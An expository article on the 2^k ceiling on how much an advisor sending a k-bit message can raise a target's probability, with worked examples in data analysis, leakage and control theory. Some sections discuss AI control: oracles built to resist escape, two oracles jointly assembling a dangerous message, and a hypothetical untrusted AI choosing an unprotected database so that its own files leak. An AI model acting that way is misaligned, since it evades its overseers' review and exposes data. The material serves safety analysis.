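# How far an advisor with imperfect foresight falls short of the 2^k limit on steering

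## The advisor, its message budget and the 2^k ceiling

An advisor is a system whose only effect on the world is the message it sends. A friend who texts directions comes close, as does a computer program that can only print a line of text. People who read the message may act on it, so the advisor can make some events more likely and others less likely. By elementary probability, an advisor that picks one of 2^k possible messages can multiply the chance of a given event by at most 2^k, compared with picking the message at random. With one bit (k = 1) it can at most double the chance, and with ten bits it can multiply it by up to 1,024.

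Computer scientists have used the 2^k limit to protect data analysts from false discoveries, and AI safety researchers have proposed using very short messages to get answers from AI systems they do not trust. The limit holds however clever the advisor is. To reach it, the advisor must know before it sends anything which message will bring the event about. An advisor that does not know this falls short, sometimes by nearly a factor of 2^k.

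### A commuter and four routes

Suppose a commuter wants to catch the 8:10 train, and each morning a friend texts her one of four routes (north, south, bridge or tunnel). The text is the only help he can give her. Because he chooses among four possible texts, his message budget is k = 2 bits (2^2 = 4). The target outcome, the event his choice may make more likely, is that she catches the train. Each route gets her there in time on only 10 mornings in 100, so if he picked one at random, she would catch the train 10% of the time. This is the base rate, p.

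Whether a route works on a given morning depends on things such as accidents, roadworks and school holidays. For one morning, these facts determine four answers, such as north no, south no, bridge yes, tunnel no. The four answers are that morning's outcome map, which shows which messages would lead to the target if sent. The friend's foresight is whatever he knows about the map when he sends the text.

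How much a perfect traffic feed would help him depends on how often the routes are clear on the same mornings. If no two routes are ever clear on the same morning, some route is clear on 40 mornings in 100, he always names it, and she catches the train 40% of the time. If all four routes are clear on the same ten mornings in 100 (public holidays, say) and jammed on all the others, the feed doesn't help and she stays at 10%. If each route clears independently of the rest, at least one is clear with probability 1 − 0.9^4, or 34.4%. Without the feed, she catches the train 10% of the time in all three cases.

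The steering factor is the chance of the target when the advisor chooses, divided by the base rate. With the feed, it is 4 on the separate mornings, 1 on the shared mornings and 3.44 on the independent ones. Steering in bits is the base-2 logarithm of this factor, which is 2, 0 and 1.78 respectively.

### Why the factor cannot exceed 2^k

Let T_m be the event that message m would lead to the target if the advisor sent it. T_m is a fact about the world, so it can hold even when the advisor sends a different message. For example, the bridge may be clear on a morning when the friend says "tunnel".

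The advisor succeeds when it sends some message m and T_m holds. It sends exactly one message, so these ways of succeeding exclude one another and their probabilities add up:

P(success) = Σ P(m is sent and T_m), summed over all 2^k messages.

Each term describes a special case of T_m, so it can be no larger than P(T_m):

P(success) ≤ Σ P(T_m).

The sum on the right has a simple value. A random draw sends each message with probability 1/2^k, so the base rate p is the sum of the P(T_m) divided by 2^k. Turn that round and the sum is 2^k times p. Hence

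P(success) ≤ 2^k · p.

No probability exceeds 1, so the steering factor cannot exceed 1/p either. The ceiling is the smaller of 2^k and 1/p.

The inequality holds however the advisor chooses its messages, even if it has unlimited computing power and understands human psychology perfectly. But the message count must include every message available to it. If the advisor may also stay silent, silence counts as one more message. If it can choose which of 16 moments to answer at, and the timing affects anything, it has four more bits.

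The only inequality in the proof comes from replacing "m is sent and T_m" with T_m. The two sides are equal when the replacement adds nothing, which means that the advisor sends m whenever T_m holds, for every m. It cannot send two messages at once, so the events T_m must also never overlap. One requirement falls on the world, where each favourable circumstance must have exactly one message that exploits it, and the other falls on the advisor, which must recognise the circumstance and send that message. (When 2^k · p is greater than 1, overlaps are unavoidable. The ceiling is then 1/p, and an advisor reaches it if some message always works and it always sends one that does.)

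### The same bound in data analysis

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proved the bound while studying a different problem, which was how much earlier tests on a dataset can make later conclusions from it unreliable. An analyst who keeps returning to the same dataset chooses each new test based on what the earlier ones showed, and after enough rounds may have found a pattern that exists only in that dataset.

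In their setting, the dataset corresponds to the state of the world, the summary of earlier results to the message, and a mistake to the target. For each fixed summary y, there is a set of datasets, R(y), on which the next analysis would go wrong, and a random dataset falls into that set with probability at most β. But the summary comes from the same dataset, so y is not fixed in advance. Dwork and colleagues show that the chance of a mistake is still at most β times the number of possible summaries, which is 2^k · β if the summary fits in k bits. Their one-line proof uses the union bound, the rule that the chance of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their chances. It assumes nothing about where the data come from. If the analyst has received 20 bits of feedback, and the next test would mislead with probability one in a billion for any fixed feedback, the risk is at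 most about one in a thousand.

Here β caps the risk for every message, whereas p is an average over messages, so the version with p is slightly stronger. Dwork and colleagues wanted a guarantee against the worst possible case of an analyst overfitting by accident, so they did not need to ask how close a chooser who wants the event can get to the bound.

The same paper introduces a second quantity, max-information, that also covers long messages which barely depend on the data. It is the smallest k such that seeing the output never makes any dataset more than 2^k times as probable as before. *Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) uses it to correct significance tests. An analyst who picks a test after looking at the data, through a procedure with k bits of max-information, should divide the significance threshold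 by 2^k. With ten bits, the usual 0.05 becomes about 0.00005.

A short message does not by itself keep max-information low. Suppose an advisor sends one of its two messages only on one day in a million, and always for the same reason. When that message arrives, it multiplies the probability of the reason by a million, although it is only one bit long. Dwork and colleagues handle this by allowing a small probability of failure, and they remark that the result is slightly weaker than the union bound. Their method replaces 2^k · p with twice its square root. For ten bits and a base rate of 1 in 10,000, that gives 64%, which is much weaker than the union bound's 10.24%. Shannon's mutual information, the usual measure of how much one thing tells about another, is no better as a safeguard because it averages over cases. By the formula in the same paper, ten bits of it can raise the probability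 of an event from 1 in 10,000 to about 38%.

### Low-bandwidth oracles

In AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that its operators confine to answering questions. Its answers are then its one remaining way to influence what people do. An early forum post, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, describes a system asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. The proof could be valid and still contain a hidden threat to whoever reads it. The post suggests a filter that checks the proof and reports only whether the system succeeded. This reduces the message to a single bit, and people can think through everything that bit might do.

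Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, turned the idea into a design called the low-bandwidth oracle. They assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it is trying to escape, and that at least one of its possible outputs would let it do so. The operators therefore write a list of allowed answers and leave out any that could lead to escape. In the extreme case, the list is "yes" and "no". For more general questions, the operators estimate the length of the shortest harmful message and allow only shorter ones. In *Contest*, a 2019 post offering $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle, Armstrong listed this as one of the two safest designs, along with an oracle that has to answer as if nobody would read the answer.

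This safety argument assumes that no answer on the list would lead to escape. Armstrong and O'Rourke don't estimate the risk that one would, but the ceiling limits how far an oracle can raise it above the risk from a random answer. If a random yes or no would lead to escape with probability one in a million, even the most ingenious oracle can raise that to at most two in a million.

The ceiling rises quickly when messages combine. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine operators who trust any message of up to 5 bits and have a question with 1,024 possible answers. They might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. If they cannot check the first half before asking for the second, each oracle can supply part of a dangerous message, and the ceiling rises from 32 messages for one oracle to 32 × 32 = 1,024 for the pair. A single oracle that maximizes its reward over many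 questions raises the same problem, so Armstrong and O'Rourke want it to maximize only the reward for its next answer.

They also say the design is least suited to questions where the oracle can make an unlikely possibility likely just by naming it, as when a stock rises because the oracle picked it. In the terms used above, the answer to such a question has a large effect on the outcome map's verdict, and the oracle can see which answer has that effect.

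### Ten bits and a one-in-10,000 target

Suppose an advisor with k = 10 has 1,024 messages to choose from, and its target has a base rate of 1 in 10,000. Each message has the same chance of success, independent of the others. The ceiling on the chance of success is 1,024 × 0.0001 = 10.24%.

An advisor with perfect foresight reads the whole outcome map and sends a message that works, if there is one. It fails only when all 1,024 messages would fail, which has probability 0.9999^1024, or 90.27%. So it succeeds 9.73% of the time, a steering factor of about 973.

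The advisor falls half a percentage point short of the ceiling because sometimes more than one message would work. The ceiling equals the average number of messages that would work, 0.1024. With probability 9.24% exactly one message works, and the advisor loses nothing. With probability 0.49% two or more work. All of them count towards the average, but the advisor can use only one, and the extra messages don't help on the nine days in ten when none works.

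At the other extreme, a blind advisor's choice does not depend on the state of the world. It has no basis for preferring one message over another, so its success rate is 0.01%, the same as that of a random draw.

These three figures split the shortfall into two parts. Overlap loss is the distance from the ceiling down to perfect foresight. No improvement in the advisor can recover it, because it arises when several messages succeed in the same circumstances and none succeeds in others. Foresight loss is the distance from perfect foresight down to what the advisor achieves. For the blind advisor, the overlap loss is 0.51 percentage points and the foresight loss is 9.72, so lack of foresight accounts for about 95% of the gap. In bits its share is larger, at 9.93 of the ten bits available, with overlap taking the other 0.07. Advisors with some foresight fall between the blind advisor and perfect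 foresight. Where they fall depends on how much they know and, if they score every message with a noisy predictor, on how well the scores track the truth.

Overlap loss is small here because few messages work. At the same base rate, it grows as the message budget increases, then shrinks once the budget has more messages than the advisor needs.

| k | Messages | Ceiling on success | Perfect foresight | Blind advisor |
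|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 0.32% | 0.32% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10.24% | 9.73% | 0.01% |
| 13 | 8,192 | 81.92% | 55.9% | 0.01% |
| 14 | 16,384 | 100% | 80.6% | 0.01% |
| 16 | 65,536 | 100% | 99.9% | 0.01% |

The worst point comes at 10,000 messages, where the ceiling just reaches 100% and perfect foresight achieves about 63%.

The figures in this table depend heavily on the assumption that messages succeed or fail independently, which is unlikely to hold for real messages. Suppose the 1,024 messages are 32 pieces of advice, each in 32 paraphrases that succeed or fail together. Perfect foresight then gives a success rate of 0.32%, the figure in the first row, and ten bits of message provide about five bits of steering. If the reader ignores every message except on rare days when any message would work, even perfect foresight provides no steering.

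### When one bit is enough

An advisor with a tiny message budget can still do harm when the harmful outcome has a high base rate. Suppose a company asks an untrusted AI system for a plan to run a large medical computation, and reviewers check the plan so closely that the system has only one free choice left, between two respectable databases. One ships without a password. The engineers will forget to set one, and within hours outsiders will find the server and copy the AI system's own files from it. The other database makes the engineers set a password, and nothing leaks.

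An advisor with no aim of its own, choosing by coin flip, would leak the files half the time. An advisor that aims for the leak names the open database, and the leak is close to certain. The steering factor is 2, exactly the ceiling for one bit. That bit adds 50 percentage points to the probability of a leak, while the best possible advisor with 1,024 messages and a one-in-10,000 target adds 10.23. The ceiling limits the ratio but doesn't restrict the starting probability, which here is already one half.

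The system in this story also needs very little foresight. It needs one general fact about databases and careless engineers, and does not have to predict who will scan the server or when. A blind advisor that recommended the open database in every plan would do just as well. The blind advisor in the ten-bit example gained nothing because it had no reason to prefer one message over another. When one message is reliably better than the rest, an advisor can choose it without information about the day's circumstances.

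The story arguably gives the system a very convenient bit. Suppose the reviewers instead draw two complete plans at random and let the system pick one. Each plan has a 50% chance of using the open database, so letting the system pick raises the chance of getting such a plan from 50% to 75%. In the remaining quarter of cases, both plans are safe and the system can do nothing. Now suppose the system can flip any one of the 1,000 binary decisions in a plan, or none. Reviewers who counted altered bits would badly underestimate its budget, because it changes at most one bit but chooses among 1,001 plans, which amounts to just under ten bits.

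The comparison point needs as much care as the budget. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed measuring optimisation in bits, as the negative base-2 logarithm of the fraction of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. Achieving the second best of eight outcomes scores 2 bits, because the fraction is 2/8. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a forum post that reviews several such measures, replaces the count of outcomes with their probability under some default, such as the advisor not acting. It then averages the bits over what might happen, which gives a different result from steering in bits when success is uncertain. On that measure, hitting the one-in-10,000 target scores 13.3 bits and missing it scores zero, so the ten-bit advisor with perfect foresight averages about 1.3 bits, compared with 9.93 bits of steering.

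A commenter on the post argued that finding the right default is the whole difficulty, because getting a taco is much easier in Berkeley than in a desert. In the database case, suppose the engineers would choose the password-protected database 99 times in 100 without advice. A one-bit message recommending the other database then raises the chance of a leak from 1% to nearly 100%, a factor of about 100. The proof still holds, because its base rate comes from a uniform draw over the messages, which gives 50%. For any other default the limit is 1/q, where q is the default probability of the rarest message. This limit can be far above 2^k when people would almost never have chosen that message themselves.

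## How what the advisor knows limits what it can steer

Most advisors know part of the outcome map. They have some evidence, such as a traffic report or a reader's past replies. Call this evidence Z. Once the advisor has seen Z, each message m has some probability of working, P(T_m given Z), and an advisor that wants the target sends the message for which this probability is highest. The average over the values that Z might take is the best success rate the evidence allows:

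achievable success = average over Z of [the highest P(T_m given Z) among all messages].

No other way of choosing does better on the same evidence, because a choice can depend only on Z and perhaps on coin flips, which carry no information about the world. If Z is the full outcome map, the highest probability is 1 whenever some message works, so the formula gives the success rate of perfect foresight. If Z is empty, the formula gives the largest P(T_m), the success rate of the best fixed message.

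The steering factor is the product of two ratios: the best fixed message's chance of success divided by the base rate, and the achievable chance of success divided by the best fixed message's chance. Only the second ratio depends on evidence. For the two databases, the first ratio was already 2, and evidence added nothing. The commuter's four routes are equally good on average, so the whole steering factor has to come from evidence.

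Suppose, in the version of her story where no two routes are ever clear on the same morning and some route is clear on 40 mornings in 100, that a radio station reports one of three things: the clear route is north or south, the clear route is bridge or tunnel, or no route is clear. Each of the first two reports comes on 20 mornings in 100. The friend then picks one of the two routes and is right half the time, so she catches the train on 20 mornings in 100, compared with 10 with the best fixed message and 40 with the perfect feed.

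Another station reports only whether any route is clear. The friend now knows whether she has a chance, but the four routes are still equally likely to be clear, and she still catches the train 10% of the time. By Shannon's measure, the report holds 0.97 bits of information about the outcome map, but the friend can't use any of it, because evidence helps only when it changes which message is best.

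### A bound based on leakage

Security researchers use the same ratio to measure how much a system's output helps an attacker. *Compositional security and collateral leakage*, a 2016 paper on leaks between components, compares the attacker's best expected gain after seeing the output with the best expected gain before. A "gain function" scores each possible guess against each possible secret. If the secret is the state of the world, the guess is the message, and the score is 1 when the message works and 0 when it doesn't, then the ratio is the achievable chance of success divided by the best fixed message's chance of success.

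The ratio depends on the gain function, which for the advisor means it depends on the target. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (2022) recounts the finding that the largest ratio over all gain functions has a simple formula. The logarithm of this largest ratio is called maximal leakage, and it measures how much the evidence could help with whichever target suits it best.

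The same quantity can describe the message itself. Write w for a state of the world and P(m|w) for the probability that the advisor sends m in that state. Then the leakage from world to message is

L = log2 of Σ max_w P(m|w), summed over all messages m.

Each message has a state in which the advisor is most likely to send it. L is the base-2 logarithm of the sum of the messages' probabilities in those states. If the advisor's choice of message doesn't depend on the state, the probabilities add up to 1 and L is zero. Each probability is at most 1 and there are at most 2^k messages, so the sum is at most 2^k and L is at most k.

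Esposito, Gastpar and Issa (2019), in *A New Approach to Adaptive Data Analysis and Learning via Maximal Leakage*, proved that the chance of success is at most 2^L times the chance of the best fixed message. Like Dwork and colleagues, they wanted to protect data analysts from false discoveries. Their proof uses a measure of how far each message shifts the probabilities of the states, but a direct route takes three lines. Success means that the world is in some state w, the advisor sends m, and m works in w:

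P(success) = Σ P(w) · P(m|w), summed over all pairs in which m works in w.

Replace P(m|w) with its largest value over all states. The probabilities of the states in which m works add up to P(T_m), so

P(success) ≤ Σ max_w P(m|w) · P(T_m), summed over all m.

Finally, replace every P(T_m) with the largest of them, and what remains is the best fixed message's chance times 2^L.

Replacing each max_w P(m|w) in the middle line with 1, while leaving each P(T_m) unchanged, gives the ceiling, 2^k · p. Neither bound is always tighter. In the database case, the best fixed message succeeds almost always, so the leakage bound with L = 1 is nearly 2, too large to constrain a probability, while the ceiling correctly gives 1. When all messages are equally good on average, the leakage bound is at least as tight as the ceiling, and tighter whenever L is below k.

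L can fall below k because the advisor lacks knowledge or because noise changes its answers. Suppose operators flip an oracle's yes-or-no answer at random one time in four. Whichever answer the oracle gives, neither "yes" nor "no" comes out with probability above 3/4, so L is at most log2(1.5), or 0.58 bits. Even an oracle that knows everything can then make its target outcome at most 1.5 times as likely as the better fixed answer would.

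Esposito and colleagues also show that later processing never increases leakage, and that the total leakage of a series of messages is at most the sum of the limits on each message. Ten messages that leak at most 0.1 bits each can therefore at most double the best fixed chance together. The advisor that saves one of its two messages for one day in a million has about 20 bits of max-information but only one bit of maximal leakage.

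### One bit, spread out or concentrated

Because mutual information is an average, advisors with the same amount of it can differ greatly in how much they can steer.

Suppose 1,024 messages are numbered in binary and exactly one wins, with each equally likely. The message budget is ten bits, and the base rate and the best fixed message's chance are both 1/1,024, or 0.098%. An advisor that always learns only the first digit of the winner's number can rule out half the messages. Its guess among the remaining 512 succeeds 0.195% of the time, a steering factor of 2.

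Another advisor learns the winner's full number one time in ten and otherwise learns nothing. It succeeds with probability 0.1 + 0.9/1,024, or 10.09%, so its steering factor is 103. Both advisors learn one bit on average, but the first learns one bit every time, while the second learns ten bits a tenth of the time.

| What the advisor learns | Average information | Chance of success | Steering factor | Leakage L |
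|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 0.098% | 1 | 0 bits |
| First digit, every time | 1 bit | 0.195% | 2 | 1 bit |
| Whole number, one time in ten | 1 bit | 10.09% | 103 | 6.7 bits |
| A tip that is right 16.4% of the time | 1 bit | 16.4% | 168 | 7.4 bits |
| Whole number, every time | 10 bits | 100% | 1,024 | 10 bits |

The advisor in the fourth row always gets a tip naming one message, and when the tip is wrong, each of the other messages is equally likely to be the winner. This advisor never knows whether the tip is right, but it does better than the advisor that is certain a tenth of the time. In every row, the steering factor equals 2^L, so the leakage bound is exact for this target.

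Mutual information does give a limit, but a loose one. Feldman and Steinke (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis*, proved a bound for rare events which, in bits, reads

P(success) ≤ (I + 1) / log2(1/δ).

I is the mutual information between the world and the message. δ is the probability that the message would work if the world were redrawn independently of the message, which here is 1/1,024. With one bit of information, the bound is (1 + 1)/10, or 20%. An earlier bound by Russo and Zou, which Feldman and Steinke improve on, gives about 33%.

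The proof compares two weighted coins. One comes up heads with probability s, the advisor's chance of success, and the other with probability δ. The mutual information I is a divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It compares the actual pairing of world and message with one in which they are independent. Recording only whether the message worked discards information, which can't increase a divergence, so the divergence between the two coins is at most I. It is also at least s · log2(1/δ) − 1, where the 1 allows for the uncertainty of a single coin toss. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

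Solving the coin inequality exactly, instead of allowing a full bit for the toss, lowers the limit from 20% to 16.4%. The advisor with the unreliable tip reaches this lower limit, so one bit of average information can multiply the chance of success by as much as 168. It can also leave that chance unchanged, as the report on whether any route was clear did.

For a given amount of average information, the steering factor becomes more uncertain as the message budget grows. With 20 bits, which allow about a million messages, an advisor that always learns the first digit only doubles its chance. One that learns the whole number one time in 20 also holds one bit on average, but its steering factor is about 52,000. For one bit of average information, Feldman and Steinke's bound on the chance of success falls slowly as the target gets rarer, from 10% at a base rate of one in a million to 5% at one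 in a trillion. An advisor with one bit of maximal leakage could raise the one-in-a-million chance only to two in a million.

Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018) show in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* that maximal leakage is never smaller than mutual information, so keeping maximal leakage low is stricter than keeping mutual information low. They also argue that a ratio is the natural measure for secrets that are hard to guess, such as passwords, because the chance of guessing correctly may grow many times over while the difference remains small.

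Maximal leakage can give a bound above the advisor's actual success rate, because it depends on which states are possible, not how probable they are. Suppose an advisor learns the winner's full number whenever it snows, which happens one day in ten. Every message now has a state (snow, with that message the winner) in which the advisor is certain to send it. L rises to ten bits and the leakage bound to 100%, although the advisor still succeeds only 10.09% of the time. The bound is this high because it has to cover every target, including one where a message works only if it is the winner and it is snowing. For that target, the advisor's steering factor would be 1,024, exactly what the bound allows.

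### Entropy and the Touchette–Lloyd theorem

Control theory has its own version of the question. A controller, such as a thermostat, acts on a system to keep it in some desired condition. It may act blindly, like a heater on a timer, or measure the system first. In 2000, Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on what measuring can add. They score a controller by how much it lowers the system's entropy, which is the uncertainty about the system's state in bits. A controller that holds a system steady has to lower its entropy or at least keep it from growing. The theorem is

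entropy removed ≤ the most that any blind action could remove + I,

where I is the mutual information between the system's initial state and the controller's action.

The proof in their longer 2004 paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, treats a controller that has made its measurement as a blind controller facing a narrower range of possible states. From that range, it can remove no more entropy than the best blind action could. The measurement itself accounts for the remaining I bits. The blind term has to be a maximum over all starting distributions, not just the system's actual one, because after a measurement the controller may face a distribution on which some blind action works unusually well.

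In their simplest example, the system is a single random bit, and the controller can flip it or leave it alone. A blind controller removes no entropy, because flipping a random bit leaves it random. A controller that sees the bit can set it to 0 every time, which removes the full bit of entropy. If its sensor is wrong one time in ten, the controller has 0.53 bits of information about the system and removes 0.53 bits of entropy, the most the theorem allows. Yet the chance of ending at 0 rises from 50% to 90%. This is a steering factor of 1.8, or 0.85 bits of steering, which is more than the mutual information and equal to the maximal leakage.

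A guessing game shows how unevenly the gains can arrive. A computer secretly draws one of the 32 five-bit strings at random, and a player enters a string. If the two match, the computer prints 00000. Otherwise it prints the string it drew. The player wants the printed string to have as little entropy as possible. A player who sees none of the bits should enter anything except 00000, say 11111. The output is then 00000 whenever the computer draws 00000 or 11111. A player who sees the first few bits copies them and fills in the rest with ones.

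| Bits seen | Chance that 00000 appears | Entropy of the output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.25% | 4.94 bits |
| 1 | 9.4% | 4.85 bits |
| 2 | 15.6% | 4.64 bits |
| 3 | 28.1% | 4.11 bits |
| 4 | 53.1% | 2.83 bits |
| 5 | 100% | 0 bits |

The first bit seen lowers the entropy by 0.09 bits and the fifth lowers it by 2.83. The fifth can lower it by more than one bit because the theorem limits the total reduction, although people often summarise the theorem as one bit of control per bit of information. A blind guess in this game can remove at most one bit of entropy, which happens when the computer is choosing between two strings and the player's guess merges them. With five bits of information, the limit is therefore six bits, and the player removes five. With one bit of information, the limit is two, and the player removes only 0.15.

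If the target is the string 00000, seeing all five bits multiplies the blind player's chance of winning by 16. The leakage bound allows a factor of 32, but the blind player already wins with two of the 32 draws.

### From low entropy to a chosen goal

A low-entropy outcome is predictable, but it may be bad. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and someone has to go out suitably dressed. She can take an umbrella, leave it behind or stay at home. If she stays at home every day, the outcome is certain because she always fails. This blind policy removes all the entropy, so the Touchette–Lloyd theorem cannot show that a person who is always suitably dressed has looked at the weather.

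A forum post of August 2026 addresses this by measuring distance from a chosen goal. The distance is again a divergence, and when the goal is a single outcome, it is log2(1/q), where q is the chance of that outcome averaged over the possible circumstances. The post's main inequality limits how much closer to the goal a policy can come than the best blind policy. The limit is the policy's mutual information with the circumstances, plus a correction that is zero when the policy meets the goal perfectly. The result is less well supported than the published theorem it extends, because it comes from a forum post whose author had significant help from AI models with the proofs.

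In the umbrella example, the best blind policy is to toss a coin each morning to decide whether to take the umbrella. The coin gives the right choice half the time in either weather, which puts the policy one bit from the goal. Someone who chooses correctly 99% of the time in either weather is 0.014 bits from the goal, an improvement of 0.986 bits over the blind policy. So the inequality does show that she must know something about the weather.

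Without its correction, the inequality fails for the same numbers. A person who misreads the sky one day in a hundred, and dresses for the weather on all other days, has 0.919 bits of information about the rain, but the uncorrected inequality would require at least 0.986.

The correction can be small in this example, but not when the target is rare. The advisor that learned the winning message's number one time in ten had one bit of information on average and came 6.7 bits closer to its goal than any blind advisor, so the correction must be at least 5.7 bits. The leakage bound is the more useful limit for an advisor that seldom hits a very unlikely target.

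Suppose an environment has n states and m actions, and every possible rule for moving between states is equally likely beforehand. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) show in *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers* that seeing a deterministic policy that is optimal for some non-constant reward then gives exactly n · log2(m) bits of information about the environment. With ten states and four actions, that is 20 bits, or two for each state. The result covers only optimal policies, so it does not show how much an advisor must know to succeed a tenth of the time.

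### Wentworth's password

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, conjectured that a system that observes n more bits of its environment can perform at most n more bits of optimisation. He later found a counterexample in which observing 50 bits allows about a million more bits of optimisation.

His measure of optimisation, which comes from communication theory, is how much an onlooker could learn about a system's randomly chosen goal from the outcome alone. The maximum is a form of channel capacity, the amount of information that can pass from goal to outcome. Suppose the system chooses whether to flip a random bit, and the result is the outcome. A system that can't see the bit beforehand can't change the odds of either outcome, so its capacity is zero. A system that sees it can produce whichever outcome its goal requires, so its capacity is one bit. In this case, observing one bit adds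 one bit of optimisation, as the conjecture predicts.

In the counterexample, the system enters a 50-bit password guess together with a million-bit message. The outcome is the message if the guess is right and zero otherwise. A system that doesn't know the password guesses correctly about once in 10^15 attempts, so its capacity is roughly a billionth of a bit. Once it has seen the password, it can produce any million-bit outcome. Observing those 50 bits therefore multiplies its capacity by about 2^50, whereas under the conjecture it could add at most 50 bits.

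None of this violates the 2^k limit, which applies to the chance of hitting one particular target. Capacity instead depends on how many different goals the system could make visible in the outcome. Suppose the target is one specific million-bit string. The system enters 1,000,050 bits, so k is 1,000,050. If it chose them at random, it would hit the target with probability 2^−1,000,050. With the password it succeeds every time, so its steering factor is 2^1,000,050, exactly the limit.

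Most of this steering needs no observation. A system that can't see the password can still enter the right million-bit message with any fixed password, and it succeeds with probability 2^−50. Seeing the password multiplies that chance by 2^50, so the 50 observed bits add exactly 50 bits of steering. More generally, an observation n bits long has only 2^n possible values, so it leaks at most n bits. By the leakage bound, it can therefore multiply the best fixed message's chance of success by at most 2^n. Wentworth's conjecture therefore holds if optimisation means steering beyond the best fixed message and n is the length of the observation. It fails if n is the average information, since the advisor that learned the winner's number a tenth of the time gained 6.7 bits of steering from an average of one bit of information.

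The best fixed message can itself require a lot of knowledge. A stranger who finds a 50-bit password can do very little with it without knowing which account it opens or what the account controls. Using it fully requires already knowing how the system works and which million bits to enter.

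## Choosing among many messages with a noisy predictor

An advisor with a large message budget will usually have only a rough prediction for each message. Suppose the commuter now has to drive across a city, and her friend has an app that estimates the travel time on 1,024 different routes. He texts her the route that looks fastest. A route's effect is the number of minutes it would save her that day compared with an average route. The effects are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 minutes, so about one route in six saves her more than 10 minutes, and one in 10,000 saves more than 37.

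The app's scores are noisy. The predictor correlation, ρ, measures how closely the scores track the true effects across routes. It is 1 if the scores are perfect and 0 if they are unrelated to the effects.

### The average effect of the top-scoring message

Measure effects and scores in standard deviations from their averages. If the errors are normal too, each effect splits into a part that the score predicts and a part that it doesn't:

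effect = ρ · score + √(1 − ρ²) · noise.

The noise has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and it is independent of the scores, so it still averages zero when the advisor picks the message with the highest score. The average effect of the chosen message is therefore ρ times the average of the highest score.

To see how high that score is, note that a single score exceeds some level t with a probability of roughly e^(−t²/2). Among 2^k independent scores, about one will exceed t when 2^k · e^(−t²/2) = 1, which means t = √(2k ln 2). Hence

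expected effect ≈ ρ√(2k ln 2) standard deviations.

For ten bits the square root is 3.72, a little higher than the exact average of the highest of 1,024 scores, 3.25, because the rough tail probability leaves out a factor. Using the exact average, a perfect app saves the commuter 32 minutes on average, one with ρ = 0.5 saves her 16, and one with ρ = 0.3 saves about 10.

The friend gains slowly from having more routes to choose from. Going from 10 bits to 20 gives him about a million routes instead of about a thousand, but the average top score rises only from 3.25 to 4.87. Raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.75 would help him as much as the extra 10 bits.

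### The ρ²k rule

The advisor typically reaches an effect with a base rate of about 2^(−ρ²k), found by substituting t = ρ√(2k ln 2) into e^(−t²/2). With perfect foresight, ρ is 1 and the base rate is about 2^−k. With ρ = 0.5, it is about 2^(−k/4), which an advisor with perfect foresight could reach using a quarter of the bits. With ρ = 0.3, that advisor would need only 9% of the bits.

The rule is accurate only for large k. At ten bits, the advisor with ρ = 0.5 does as well on average as a perfect advisor choosing among 12 messages. That is equivalent to 3.6 bits, while the rule gives 2.5. At 100 bits, the equivalent is about 27 bits, close to the rule's 25. Paraphrases that succeed or fail together count as a single message.

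### The one-in-10,000 target with a noisy predictor

Suppose the commuter can catch a ferry only by taking a route that saves her more than 37 minutes. This is the ten-bit example again, in which an advisor with perfect foresight succeeds 9.73% of the time.

An advisor with ρ = 0.5 sends a route whose effect averages 1.62 standard deviations, while the target is 3.72. To reach the target, the part of the effect that the advisor can't predict must add the other 2.1. That part has a standard deviation of 0.87, so it is rarely that large. Allowing for day-to-day variation in the top score, the advisor succeeds 0.9% of the time.

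| ρ | Average effect of the chosen message | Chance of hitting the target | Steering factor | Steering in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.01% | 1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.21% | 21 | 4.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 0.90% | 90 | 6.5 |
| 0.7 | 2.27 | 2.9% | 290 | 8.2 |
| 0.9 | 2.92 | 7.2% | 720 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 3.25 | 9.73% | 973 | 9.93 |

At ρ = 0.5, the advisor's success rate is 91% lower than it would be with perfect foresight, but the advisor still has 6.5 bits of steering, far more than the 2.5 bits given by the ρ²k rule. The figures differ because the rule describes how rare an effect the advisor can typically expect to reach, while the steering factor measures how much the advisor raises the chance of hitting a target fixed in advance. The advisor with ρ = 0.5 almost always misses the ferry, but it succeeds about 90 times as often as a random draw.

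The steering factor also follows a rule when the target is near √(2k ln 2), as it is here. To reach the target, the noise, which has a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²), must add (1 − ρ)√(2k ln 2). This happens with probability roughly 2^(−k(1−ρ)/(1+ρ)). Dividing that by the base rate of about 2^−k gives a steering factor of roughly 2^(2ρk/(1+ρ)), or 2ρk/(1+ρ) bits. This is 6.7 bits at ρ = 0.5 and 4.6 at ρ = 0.3, close to the exact values in the table.

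The steering factor can approach its ceiling even when the advisor almost never succeeds. When all messages are alike in advance, the factor equals 2^k times the chance that the advisor sends a particular message, given that it would work. With ρ = 0.5, a route that would catch the ferry scores about 2 on average, but it usually needs more than 3 to beat the other 1,023. The friend therefore sends it only 8.8% of the time, which gives a steering factor of 90 (8.8% of 1,024). For a one-in-a-billion target, a route that works scores about 3.1 on average and is sent 43% of the time. The same app then has a steering factor of about 440, but the chance of success is still less than one in two million.

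### The optimizer's curse

Suppose the app's estimates are unbiased, meaning that for any given route the errors average zero. For ρ to be 0.5, the estimates must have a standard deviation of 20 minutes, twice that of the true effects. The highest of 1,024 estimates then averages 65 minutes saved, but the commuter actually saves an average of 16. An advisor that took its highest estimate at face value would predict that she would catch the ferry nearly every time.

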